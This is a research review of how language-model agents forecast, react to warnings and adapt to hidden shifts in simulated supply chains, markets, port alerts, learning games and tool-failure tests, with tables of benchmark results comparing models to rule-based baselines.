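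Zhu and colleagues also tested each stage of the task separately, giving the models the correct answers to the earlier stages. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini were good at recognising which moving things mattered, but they worked out the fire's rule in only 21% and 12% of cases, respectively. When they were told the rule, their predictions of the fire three rounds ahead were about 40% accurate. When they were given the fire's correct future positions and had only to plan a route, GPT-4 succeeded 13.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 14.3%.

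A perfect forecast therefore added less than five percentage points for either model. Both forecast poorly, but they had more trouble planning around a moving obstacle, even when they knew how it would move. Prompting GPT-4 to work through the stages in order raised its success from 8.8% to 13.4% on routes of four to six steps, but only from 1.0% to 1.2% on routes of ten to twelve. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better.

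### Seasonal demand in a 2026 test

A more recent test, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), includes both trends and seasons, though not the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers had models decide how much stock to order each period. They compared the models with a standard rule that sets a stock target from the average and spread of all past demand, as if demand never changed. They also tried a combination in which the model forecasts demand and the rule calculates the order.

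The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash, with 48 instances per pattern and orders that arrive either immediately or after four periods. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever having stock left over.

| Demand | Rule alone | Model alone | Model forecasts, rule orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.780 |
| Rising trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.791 |
| Falling trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.657 |
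| Seasonal | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.661 |

On seasonal demand, the model did worse than a rule that ignores seasons. Part of that gap is unrelated to forecasting, since the model trailed by even more when demand was stable. Baek and colleagues found that, on its own, the model had stock left over in about three quarters of periods, whether running out was expensive or cheap.

The last column is a better measure of the forecasts because the rule places the orders. Gemini's forecasts improved the result by 0.14 to 0.17 on trends but not on seasonal demand. Even the gain on trends doesn't prove foresight, because the rule weights old and new sales equally, so any forecast based mainly on recent sales would beat it when demand is rising or falling.

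Baek and colleagues also used real H&M clothing sales and gave the model product descriptions and dates. The model and the rule together scored 0.537, against 0.486 for the rule alone. From the descriptions and dates, a model can expect swimwear to sell in summer before it has seen a summer in the data, while a model that only followed recent sales could not. It is unclear from the overall score how much of the gain came from such knowledge and how much from following recent sales.

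## What do agents do when they are warned?

An agent that receives a warning has to decide how much to prepare and whether there is still time, but it does not have to find a pattern in past data. In the typhoon study of November 2026, Joo and colleagues gave agents an accurate probability and enough notice to use it. Three of the four models ordered too much, and the warning raised the average cost of every supply chain that a language model ran.

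### A port that may close

An overseas factory ships goods through a port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Consumers buy between 0 and 8 units a day, 4 on average, and the agents know this. One model runs all four firms in a chain, but each firm is a separate agent that sees only its own stock and orders. All four agents share the goal of minimizing the chain's total cost.

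A warning on day 11 puts the chance of a port closure at 50%, and an update on day 15 changes it to 70% or 30%. The port authority announces its decision on day 16, and if the port closes, it stays closed from day 17 to day 19. An order takes two days to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more to arrive, so after the warning, only orders the importer places on days 11 and 12 arrive before the closure. The update comes too late for the importer to build up stock, so it is useful only for deciding whether to cut orders.

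The agents can trust the probabilities, because the port closes after exactly 70% of the updates that put the chance of closure at 70%, and after exactly 30% of those that put it at 30%. After a closure, about 12 units are waiting at the port. The port can let through at most 5 units a day and the normal flow is 4, so the queue takes 12 days to clear. Ordering more does not speed it up.

### How much extra stock makes sense

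Joo and colleagues calculate the importer's extra stock as

extra stock = k · p · D · μ

where p is the probability of a closure, D the number of days closed, μ the average daily demand and k a multiplier. With k = 1, the first warning gives 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units, which is the supply the importer can expect to lose. The update changes this to 8.4 or 3.6.

They added this buffer to a standard rule that orders enough each day to bring the firm's stock plus goods on order, minus unfilled customer orders, up to a fixed target. Over 1,000 simulated paths of customer demand, the best multiplier was 0.5, or 3 extra units at the first warning, which lowered the chain's average cost by 6.3, about 1%. The full buffer of 6 units made almost no difference to the cost, and a buffer four times that size raised it by 110.9.

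The full buffer helps less than expected partly because the factory takes time to fill orders. An extra order placed on day 11 reaches the factory on day 13. The factory keeps only about two spare units and needs three days to produce more, so much of the order can't leave until day 16 or reach the port until day 18. The full buffer also loses money on false alarms. After an update to 70%, it saves 12.5 if the port closes and wastes 18.0 if the port stays open.

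When all four firms added the full buffer, the cost rose by 62.8. The retailer and the wholesaler drew goods away from the importer just before it lost its supply. Joo and colleagues did not test a buffer at only the importer and the factory, which might work better. If the factory started producing on day 11, when it received the same warning, its goods would be ready on day 14 and could reach the importer by day 16.

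### What the agents ordered

The table shows how many more units each firm ordered on days 11 to 15 when the update raised the probability to 70% than in the same chain without a warning. One firm's order leads to further orders up the chain, so the totals count some goods more than once.

| Chain | Retailer | Wholesaler | Importer | Factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with the full buffer | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
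| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.6 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.2 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 46.8 |

Terra responded sensibly. Its importer ordered half as many extra units as under the full-buffer rule, which is about what the best multiplier implies, and its retailer and wholesaler hardly reacted. Sol's importer ordered only slightly more than under the full-buffer rule, but its retailer and wholesaler stocked up as well. Opus ordered the most at every firm. When the update lowered the probability to 30%, Opus still ordered almost four times as many extra units as the full-buffer rule.

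Each agent gave a one-sentence reason with its order. On day 11, the Sonnet retailer cited the possible closure as a reason for "ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer". The warning stays in force for five days, so if four firms each add a little every day, the chain ends up with a lot of stock.

A retailer has some reason to worry about the port, since it will eventually run short if the importer does, and it can't see how much the importer is holding. But its instructions are to minimise the cost of the whole chain, and during the closure the importer can't replace any units the retailer took early.

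### What the warning cost

The costs below are averages over the ten demand paths that the language models faced, with each course of the storm weighted by its probability.

| Chain | Average cost without warnings | Change with warnings | Paths on which warnings raised the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with the half-size buffer | 621 | −7.8 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 642 | +17.0 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 705 | +26.3 | 7 of 10 |
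| Claude Opus 5.5 | 859 | +61.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,058 | +169.4 | 10 of 10 |

The losses for Opus and Sonnet are very unlikely to be due to chance. The losses for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, and so could the rule's gain on these ten paths. The evidence that a small buffer helps comes from the full set of 1,000 paths.

False alarms account for most of Terra's and Sol's losses. When the port did close after an update to 70%, both nearly broke even. Terra spent 42.2 more on holding stock and saved 32.1 on unfilled orders, while Sol spent 54.8 more and saved 49.2. Opus spent 78.0 more on stock and saved only 10.1.

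Opus and Sonnet had little to gain from preparing, so their best response to the warning was probably to do almost nothing. Both models already held so much stock that a three-day closure hardly affected them. Without a warning, a closure added only 15.0 to the cost of the Opus chain and 14.0 to the cost of the Sonnet chain, compared with 55.1 for the chain run by the rule. But holding that much stock raised their costs in normal weather, when the Opus chain cost 44% more than the rule's and the Sonnet chain 77% more.

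On these ten paths, an unannounced typhoon costs the chain run by the rule 27.6 on average, counting both storms that close the port and storms that don't. Sonnet's response to the warning cost six times as much. Over all 1,000 paths, the typhoon costs an average of 57.7, about a third of what Sonnet's response cost.

### Late orders and goods in transit

The amount ordered explains Opus's loss but not Sonnet's. Joo and colleagues calculated how much the standard rule would lose if it ordered as many extra units as each model did. With Opus's extra units, the rule would lose 42 to 73, depending on which firms hold the stock, and Opus lost 62. With Sonnet's extra units, the rule would lose 23 to 37, but Sonnet lost 169.

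Sonnet ordered at the wrong time. The table covers the case where the port closes after an update to 70%, except for the third column, which shows orders on the day of an update to 30%. The last column shows how much the agents accounted for goods already on order.

| Chain | Share of extra orders placed on days 11–12 | Extra units on the day of an update to 30% | Extra units on days 16–19 | Goods on order taken into account |
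|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 51% | −0.1 | −4.7 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 45% | +0.6 | −5.3 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | +1.6 | −12.0 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% | +5.4 | +30.8 | at most 27% |

Suppose an importer wants 6 extra units and orders them on day 11, to arrive on day 15. If it looks only at its stock, which the order has not yet raised, it orders 6 more on each of days 12, 13 and 14. It has then ordered 24 units, four times what it wanted, and only half of them can arrive before the port closes. If it also counts goods on order, it stops after the first 6.

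To measure this, Joo and colleagues estimated how much an agent cuts its order for each extra unit in transit, as a percentage of how much it cuts its order for each extra unit in stock. An agent that fully counted its goods in transit would score 100%. People playing a similar supply-chain game in John Sterman's 1989 experiment averaged 34%. Sonnet's importer scored 27% and its wholesaler 13%. Its retailer ordered more when more goods were in transit.

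During the closure, Sonnet's importer ordered about 2.2 extra units a day, none of which could arrive until the port reopened. Its wholesaler kept ordering more from the importer than it would have without a warning. The importer ran down its stock, and the port's limit of 5 units a day kept it from catching up. Each unfilled unit costs 1 per day, and the importer's total shortage cost rose from 64 to 191. This increase accounts for well over half of the cost the warning added for Sonnet when the port closed.

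Opus took reasonable account of goods in transit and cut its orders sharply once the closure was certain. Its problem was that the stated probability had a much larger direct effect on its importer's orders than on those of any other model's importer. The researchers estimate that a 50% warning alone added about 2.4 units a day to the Opus importer's order, compared with 0.8 for Terra's.

These results come from four models made by two companies, all set to low reasoning effort. More reasoning might help with a task that requires adding up delivery times. All the agents had the same prompt wording, and each model had only ten demand paths. They also faced just one storm, with a three-day closure. In the researchers' port data, ports lost a median of 1.8 days of traffic per disruption. With a six-day closure, the formula would give 12 units at the first warning, and some of the orders that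 look excessive here would be about right. Testing several closure lengths would show whether the agents order more for longer closures or order a similar amount regardless.

### Early alerts about drug shortages

*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar increase in stockpiling. Language models play a drug's manufacturers, a group of hospitals that buys the drug, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can issue public alerts. Each step is a quarter of a year. In the markets in this comparison, every manufacturer has a 5% chance each quarter of temporarily losing a fifth of its capacity.

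Under one policy, the FDA issues alerts only after confirming a shortage. Under the other, it also warns of possible disruptions based on early signs. With early warnings, the buyer's average stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9%, while total supply hardly changed. Manufacturers mostly chose not to expand because they were unsure of future demand.

The buyer's instructions largely specify this response, so it shouldn't be read as panic. They allow stockpiling only after credible signals of a shortage, such as FDA alerts. They also list purchasing options, including an extra 10% to 20% when there are early warning signs, and the average of 16.9% falls within that range. An agent that followed its prompt would have produced much the same result.

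The right amount of stockpiling is also unclear. Holding an unused unit costs 0.1 a quarter, and the penalty for an unmet unit of patient demand is 1.1. If the penalty is the only loss from a shortage, an extra unit is worth holding whenever the chance of needing it is above about 9%. But the buyer also saves the purchase price of 1 on a unit it never receives. Counting that saving, a shortage costs only 0.1 more than filling the need, and stockpiling is almost never worthwhile. The instructions give patient safety the same weight as cost, so a reasonable buyer could defend quite different amounts.

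Alerts did help when they reached firms that could add supply. In a separate test of shortages that began when a manufacturer stopped production, Cui and colleagues turned the alerts off. The simulated shortages then lasted 19.1% longer on average than the historical ones, compared with 4.5% longer when alerts were on. Without a public signal they trusted, manufacturers were more reluctant to expand, and the buyer still stockpiled once deliveries fell short.

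### Hurricane forecasts and alert levels

In one benchmark, models did too little after a warning more often than too much. *CyPortQA* (Kuai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,917 scenarios built from 90 real storms that threatened US ports between 2015 and 2023. A model receives the official forecast maps, wind tables and written advisories from some point in the four and a half days before landfall. In one set of questions, the model must choose which alert level the Coast Guard should set for the port. The four levels, Whiskey, X-Ray, Yankee and Zulu, become stricter as dangerous winds get closer.

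| Model | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 29% | 61% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22% | 58% | 22% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 22% | 43% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 | 10% | 37% | 10% |

The rows for Mistral and Gemma add up to far less than 100%, perhaps because many of their answers named no valid level. Every model chose too low a level more often than too high a level, but this is weaker evidence of complacency than it looks, because guessing can produce the same pattern. If the four levels are the possible answers, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time, and only two models did better. When the correct level is Zulu, a guess is too low 75% of the time and never too high. To interpret the rates, we would need to know how often each level was correct.

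Kuai and colleagues also had the models write instructions for ships and port facilities, which another model graded. The grader rated between 43% and 70% of the plans too weak and at most 17% too strict. In the example they discuss in detail, the plans give vague advice, such as to monitor conditions, and none mentions the rules for waterfront facilities. The plans may have been weak because the models lacked knowledge of the Coast Guard's procedures, rather than because they underestimated the storm.

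Errors in estimating the time until landfall may also have contributed. The models' estimates tended towards 24 hours, and most models were more accurate a day before landfall than 12 hours before. A model that estimates 24 hours when only 12 remain will set too low an alert. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

### A festival with a known date

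In CoffeeBench, a simulated coffee trade, the announced events are certain to happen. The model under test runs one of two roasters for 90 days. A festival quadruples demand from day 40 to day 53. Accurate weather forecasts appear three days ahead and include the expected effect on demand, which is a 20% drop for a heatwave and a 25% rise for a cold snap. A week of bad weather, also announced three days ahead, begins between days 22 and 30. It cuts the farms' output to 40% of normal and raises their costs by half.

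A good roaster would work backwards from these dates. A farm needs three days to produce and ship beans, roasting takes another day, and delivery to the shops takes one more. Coffee for the first day of the festival therefore has to start at the farm by about day 35, unless someone already has beans in stock. Roasted coffee keeps for 21 days, so it is safe to prepare this early.

The formula from the typhoon study also gives the stock a roaster needs for the week of bad weather. The two farms can produce 80 kg of beans a day, so a roaster that normally gets half of that loses 60% of 40 kg a day for seven days, or 168 kg. The supply cut is certain, so p is 1. The roaster can store only 120 kg, enough to cover the loss for five of the seven days. Filling the store as soon as the announcement comes would be reasonable, if the farms have the beans to sell.

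Sugiura and colleagues describe the rule-based roaster as stocking up before these events, but do not report whether any of the models did. The roaster earned an average of $3,163, more than three of the eight models, but its results varied so much between runs that this ranking means little. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra earned $15,925 and $14,369, respectively. Sonnet gained much of its lead by bargaining down the price of beans, and both models sold at high prices, so their profits are not evidence that they prepared for the festival.

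For $2,500, a roaster can raise its daily roasting limit from 50 to 90 kg and its storage from 120 to 180 kg, starting three days later. GPT-6 Astra bought this upgrade in one of its three runs, and no other model bought it. Declining was probably right, because the farms can't produce enough beans for both roasters to use the extra roasting capacity, so the lack of purchases is weak evidence that the models failed to prepare.

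Storage limits also reduce what an agent could gain by stocking up for the festival. Sugiura and colleagues optimistically estimate that the roaster sells about 32 kg a day over the whole run. At that rate, a full store would add less than four days' sales to a two-week festival. Comparing each model's stock on day 39 with its usual level would at least show which ones filled their stores. The researchers have published the full records of the runs, so others could check this.

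### Too much after a warning, too little without one

The typhoon agents over-prepared for an announced closure, while most agents in EnterpriseArena, the lender simulation, raised too little money for an unannounced squeeze. Some of this difference probably comes from the task rather than the warning, since Opus and Sonnet held more stock than the rule even without a typhoon warning, and Gemini 3 Flash usually had stock left over in the inventory tests by Baek and colleagues. An ordering agent has to enter a number every day and can prepare by making it a little larger. The lender's easiest option is to let the month pass, and preparing requires a separate request that may fail.

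The warning's prominence may also matter. In the typhoon study, the notice appears near the end of a short prompt every day from day 11 on, and every Opus and Sonnet agent mentioned the storm or the port in every reason it gave during the warning. In the lender simulation, the agent had to look up market data with a tool. But prominence can't be the full explanation, because Terra received the same prompt as Opus and its extra orders were about a quarter as large. In the hurricane benchmark, forecasts make up most of the model's input, yet the models set their alerts too low. Researchers could test the effect of prominence by sending the same notice about a port that the chain doesn't use.

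Treating a 50% risk as if it were larger would also explain only some of the results. An importer that was certain of the closure would want 12 extra units, twice the full buffer, but Opus ordered more than three times as much as the full-buffer rule, so even certainty wouldn't justify its orders. The models did order more after an update to 70% than after one to 30%. The difference that day was 1.1 units for Terra, 2.4 for Sol, 5.8 for Sonnet and 7.9 for Opus, compared with 3.9 for the full-buffer rule, so Terra and Sol responded too little to the change and Sonnet and Opus responded too much. A warning of 10%, for which the full buffer is only 1.2 units, would be a better test of whether agents treat any warning as serious.

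Ignoring lead times could explain both kinds of error. An agent that judges its safety by what it holds today will do nothing while its balance looks healthy, then ask for money too late for it to arrive. Qwen3.5-397B did this in the lender simulation. After a warning, such an agent will order too much, because its stock stays low for the four days before deliveries arrive, however much it has already bought. This fits Sonnet's behaviour in the typhoon study well, though not Opus's.

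Joo and colleagues suggest a simple experiment to check this. Their prompt lists stock, unfilled orders and goods on order as three separate numbers. A version that also showed the combined total would save the agent the addition. If Sonnet orders late because it neglects goods in transit, its late orders should mostly disappear, while Opus should still order too much.

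## How quickly do agents change course after a hidden shift?

When nobody announces a shift, an agent has to notice it from its own results. Noticing late delays adaptation and makes future shifts harder to anticipate. For example, a lender can learn that missed payments rise before a credit squeeze only if it knows roughly when past squeezes began. If it dates a squeeze a year late, it will look for warning signs in the wrong months.

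### Two planets

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), three models played a noisy version of the reversal task. On each of 250 trials, the model chooses one of two planets, E or V, and wins or loses 100 coins. At first E wins 80% of the time and V 20%. In a second state both win half the time, and in a third V wins 80% and E 20%. The prompt lists every earlier choice and result, and includes a warning that the better planet may change several times and that even the better planet sometimes loses.

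The state changes once the player has made the right choice in at least 7 of its last 10 trials, or after 16 trials if that hasn't happened. The three states come in the same order under the fixed schedule, while either of the other two can come next under the random schedule.

Win-stay is the share of wins after which the player chooses the same planet again, and lose-shift is the share of losses after which it changes planets. Win-stay was above 93% for all three models. The table gives their other results, averaged over 200 runs per schedule. The human figures appear to come from an earlier experiment, so the conditions may differ somewhat.

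| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Trials spent on the old planet after a change | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| Humans | – | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

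A single loss is weak evidence, so a low lose-shift rate is not a fault in itself. Suppose there are only two states, and the planets swap with a 10% chance before each trial. A player who is 90% sure of its planet is still 69% sure after one loss, but only 32% sure after a second loss in a row, so it should stay after the first loss and leave after the second. After a swap, this player would spend 2.8 trials on the old planet on average, about as many as the humans did. Gemini and GPT-5.2 tolerated too many losses in a row, and took more than seven trials to leave even under the fixed schedule.

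DeepSeek barely reacted to losses. Under the fixed schedule it won 84 trials, fewer than the 125 a player tossing a coin would win on average. A player can do worse than chance because a state ends soon after the player gets it right and otherwise lasts the full 16 trials.

Wang and colleagues found that all three models stayed longer with the old planet under the random schedule, yet gave up fewer coins after each change. They suggest that the models respond to unpredictability by committing more firmly, but the way they count could explain this more simply. Under the random schedule, planet E can be better, then neither planet, then E again. By my calculation from the switching rule, when a state has a better planet, a quarter of the time it is the same planet as in the last state that had one.

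Staying put is then correct, but the published formula still counts it as sticking with the old planet. Such cases would raise the count and lower the losses.

The models don't appear to have routinely exploited the fixed schedule by switching early. The schedule fixes the order of the states, but their timing depends on the player's choices. An attentive player could still work out that E becomes the better planet once the player has chosen V correctly often enough, and could leave V before the first loss. Wang and colleagues don't report a measure of early switching, and they plot choices around the changes only for the random schedule. But a player who switched early would spend no trials on the old planet after a change, while the best model averaged seven. All three models also won fewer trials when the order was predictable, though this is weaker evidence because the better planet always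 alternates under the fixed schedule, which makes it harder for a slow player.

The models may be slow to change course for different reasons. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to the choices to estimate how much a player's rating of a planet changes after each result. Under the fixed schedule, DeepSeek's rating moved 42% of the way towards the result after a win but only 3% after a loss. Gemini's moved about 25% after either, but Gemini then almost always chose the planet it rated higher, even if the margin was small. In a second version of the learning model, where a result for one planet also changes the rating of the other, Gemini also learned less from losses than from wins. Whether the two models are slow for different reasons therefore depends on which version is more accurate.

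### Tools that stop working

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) had agents arrange meetings over 90 turns using three groups of calendar tools that do the same job. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the other two always fail. The working group changes without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65. Noise can't explain slow reactions to these changes, because every failure is informative. The agent also keeps its full history and could find the working group in any turn by trying one tool from each group.

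At turns 40 and 65, Ye saved each run and continued it in three ways. In one, an earlier group started working again; in another, a different group took over; and in the third, nothing changed. The third is the control, which shows how often the agent would have failed anyway. The table gives the share of turns after turn 40 in which agents completed the task, with 16 runs per model.

| Model | No shift (B keeps working) | Return to A | First use of C |
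|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did best largely because it called several groups in the same turn, even when nothing had changed. An agent that calls every group doesn't need to notice a shift. This precaution requires extra calls, and in the control only about half of GPT-5.5's calls went to the working group. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye ran only six times, also called several groups when C took over, and it completed 99% of its turns.

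DeepSeek tended to settle on one group. In one run it started with A and did not follow the shifts to B and then C. On turn 41 it tried two tools from A, wrote "All failed", took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead and drafted the email. It repeated this routine for the next 25 turns. In another run, MiMo responded to the shift with eight calls instead of three, but they all went to A and B.

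These agents saw the failures and still didn't look elsewhere. Ye also tried a clearer error message saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable. It made almost no difference to how well GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek adapted, though there were only four or five runs of each.

An explicit instruction worked much better for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. It told the agent to reuse whatever had just succeeded and to switch groups as soon as a tool failed. Ye's accuracy score is the product of the shares of calls that go to the working group after each shift. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo's and Gemini's hardly changed. GPT-5.5 had already been completing most tasks, so part of its gain came from dropping extra calls.

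The instruction suits this test because a failure always means that the whole group is down. In the planet game, while the state stayed the same, a player who switched after every loss would win only 68% of trials, and a player who stayed on the better planet would win 80%. An agent that works in both kinds of environment has to judge how strongly a single failure indicates a shift.

### Outdated advice on a bus route

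*LongBusBench* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tests an agent on a simulated bus route where good advice becomes outdated and later becomes good again. A late bus has more passengers to pick up, which delays it further, while the bus behind catches up. Holding buses at stops can even out the gaps. The agent, GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, chooses one of seven programmes every 15 minutes, six of which hold buses to different degrees. It sees a recommendation and how each programme performed on four earlier days.

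The regime-shift experiment has one hour of normal conditions, then four hours of changed conditions, then three more normal hours. Nobody tells the agent about either change. During the four changed hours, the programme that was best in normal conditions is at least 10% worse than the best alternative.

Hu and Wang's system, MEMBus, adds a memory component that detects changes with fixed rules rather than a language model. It compares the number of waiting passengers with the number predicted from past records. Each large mismatch counts against the current programme, and three in a row are enough to suspend it. The component then tries alternatives, and reinstates the old programme once the queues match that programme's records again in two consecutive reviews.

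The table gives average passenger waiting times over the whole eight hours on 16 routes where switching programmes could make a real difference.

| Controller | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No holding | 1,022 |
| Original programme all day | 675 |
| LLM with an ordinary memory of records and lessons | 665 |
| LLM with the change-detecting memory | 633 |
| Change-detecting memory without an LLM | 611 |
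| Perfect switching with hindsight | 560 |

The change-detecting memory helped the LLM but did slightly better on its own, closing 56% of the gap between never switching and switching perfectly, compared with 37% when the LLM made the final choice. In a related comparison, an LLM without the memory received the outdated recommendation and live feedback. Its passengers waited 22.8% longer than with the memory alone, and it did worse on all 16 routes.

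Even with the change-detecting memory, the LLM was slow to abandon the original programme after it became outdated. Across a larger set of routes, it took 2.5 hours of a four-hour period, compared with 3.75 hours with ordinary memory. The difference was greater after normal conditions returned. Among runs that had abandoned the original programme, the agent with change-detecting memory went back to it 98% of the time, compared with 12% for the agent with ordinary memory. As *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* points out, old evidence can become useful again when a regime returns, so an agent that deletes it has to learn the same thing twice.

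The LLM also rejected good advice when conditions worsened gradually. In a seven-day test with steadily rising load, the memory component eventually recommended no holding. In one version of the system, the LLM followed every recommendation on the first day, 55% on the fourth and 2% on the seventh. Passengers in that version waited 18% longer over the week than when the component acted on its own advice. Hu and Wang attribute the rejections to the model relying more on results from the original four days than on the newer recommendation.

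The same trust in records can protect an agent from bad advice. When Hu and Wang replaced the recommendation with a poor one but left the records accurate, five of the seven models overruled it in about 85% or more of reviews. Relying on records works only while they are up to date, and in the lender simulation GPT-5.4 kept using old cash figures.

### Price limits in plain view

LLM agents adapted much faster in a simulated energy market. In Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, households with solar panels sell electricity to their neighbours by auction. The grid buys electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sells it at 20, so any price in between benefits both neighbours.

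One group of bidders used a simple learning algorithm that usually picks the price with the highest average reward so far and occasionally tries a random one. Another group used GPT-5 mini. Once the algorithm had learned, the two groups did about equally well. Lotfi and colleagues then raised both grid prices by 7 cents, to 17 and 27 cents, and tested the bidders without further training. The algorithm did worse than random bidding, while the LLM did about as well as before.

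This shift was not hidden from the LLM, because its prompt states both grid prices and its last ten bids and rewards. The random bidders also drew their bids from the new range. Only the learning algorithm still relied on rewards from the old range. A buyer that had learned to bid 15 cents would now never find a willing seller, because the grid pays sellers 17.

The result shows that an LLM can use new information immediately when the prompt contains it, which is an advantage over an algorithm that only tracks past rewards. It doesn't show that the LLM can detect a change from its own results. The algorithm's weakness was also partly due to its design. If it had learned a rule of bidding halfway between the two grid prices, instead of a fixed bid of 15 cents, it would have moved to 22 cents at once.

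### Can a transformer detect a change at all?

LLMs are transformers, neural networks that use components called attention heads to look up information from earlier in their input. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers can do the calculation needed to detect a shift, at least for a simple problem. Slow detection may therefore not be due to a limit of the design.

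In their problem, a sequence of numbers follows one linear rule up to an unknown point and another rule afterwards. The best predictor considers every point k at which the change might have happened. For each one, it makes a forecast mₖ using only the data since k, and then averages the forecasts:

forecast = Σₖ αₖ·mₖ

Here αₖ is the probability that the change happened at k, given the data so far. If the probability is 90% for a change after step 12 and 10% for a change after step 13, the forecasts for those two cases get weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

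Dudley and colleagues describe a transformer that does this in stages. It keeps running totals of the data, so it can summarize the data since any candidate shift point without rereading the sequence. For example, subtracting the total up to step 12 from the total up to step 20 leaves the total for steps 13 to 20. The transformer then calculates a forecast and a probability for each candidate and combines them. They prove that for any margin of error, however small, some transformer stays within that margin of the best predictor.

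The construction uses roughly one attention head for each possible date of the shift, so it needs one head if the date is known and 11 if the shift could fall on any of 11 dates. With no information about timing, every earlier step is a candidate, so the number of heads grows with the length of the history. The number of layers stays the same for a given accuracy. The proof doesn't rule out a smaller network that does the same job.

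The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, so Dudley and colleagues tested whether training could find them. They trained small transformers on sequences of 30 steps with one change between steps 10 and 20, and the predictions came close to the best possible. Networks that weren't given the date of the change hedged against an early one, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate before it came. Their errors still jumped at the change, and they needed several more observations to recover. A network given the date in advance avoided most of the jump.

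These small networks trained on sequences that always contained exactly one change, within a narrow window. An LLM learns mainly from text, where predicting the next word rarely requires this calculation, so it may never learn to do it reliably. Results from the planet game suggest that Gemini and GPT-5.2 can do it only roughly, if at all.

When someone knows the date of a change, telling the model is an easy remedy. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of policy changes that affected the spread of disease in Thailand. Without retraining, its errors fell by about 25% for forecasts made just before a change. The benefit faded afterwards, as the model received new case numbers that reflected the change.

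## Why do agents that notice a problem often fail to act on it?

Detecting a change helps an agent only if it then acts differently, and several of the agents described so far did not. In the lender simulation, for example, Qwen3.5-397B ran dozens of forecasts but asked for money only when it had almost none left. SMB Bench, the produce-buying simulation from November 2026, best measures the gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Bansal and colleagues can return to any morning of a run, place a different order and see what it would have earned.

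### A produce buyer's quarter

The agent buys 18 to 20 perishable products for a wholesaler over 90 days. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six regular accounts, all restaurants or caterers. Each morning, the agent starts a fresh conversation that shows a status page and its notebook. It can search the sales records, read suppliers' offers, place orders and edit its notes. Fixed rules then determine what happens for the rest of the day.

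Some effects of the agent's decisions are hidden or delayed. Sales records don't include what shoppers would have bought while a shelf was empty. If the store sold 9 kg of a product on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of 16 hours, demand was probably closer to 18 kg. In some versions of the simulation, accounts that receive less than they ordered cut their later orders, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduced their business by two thirds. The agent can prevent these shortfalls by switching on "cover", which automatically buys missing goods on the local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

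SMB Bench has normal, customer-loss and supplier-shock versions of each business. Because agents can't foresee the supplier shock on day 21, the benchmark tests how they respond to delayed consequences, not whether they anticipate a regime shift. Agents can partly prevent the customer losses, though, because these follow from their own shortfalls. An agent that suspected this could protect its accounts before any customer cut an order.

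The score is the change in the business's value over the quarter, including a deduction for orders that unhappy customers are expected to withhold afterwards. Sixteen models completed 859 runs, about three per task. The table shows average profit for selected models and combines the customer-loss and supplier-shock versions as "changed".

| Buyer | All tasks ($) | Normal ($) | Changed ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
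| Solver that knows the future | 16,923 | – | – |
| Scripted expert | 10,795 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7,749 | 10,145 | 6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 7,703 | 9,346 | 6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7,275 | 12,545 | 4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | 6,412 | 10,051 | 4,592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5,404 | 10,331 | 2,941 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,501 | 4,597 | −46 |
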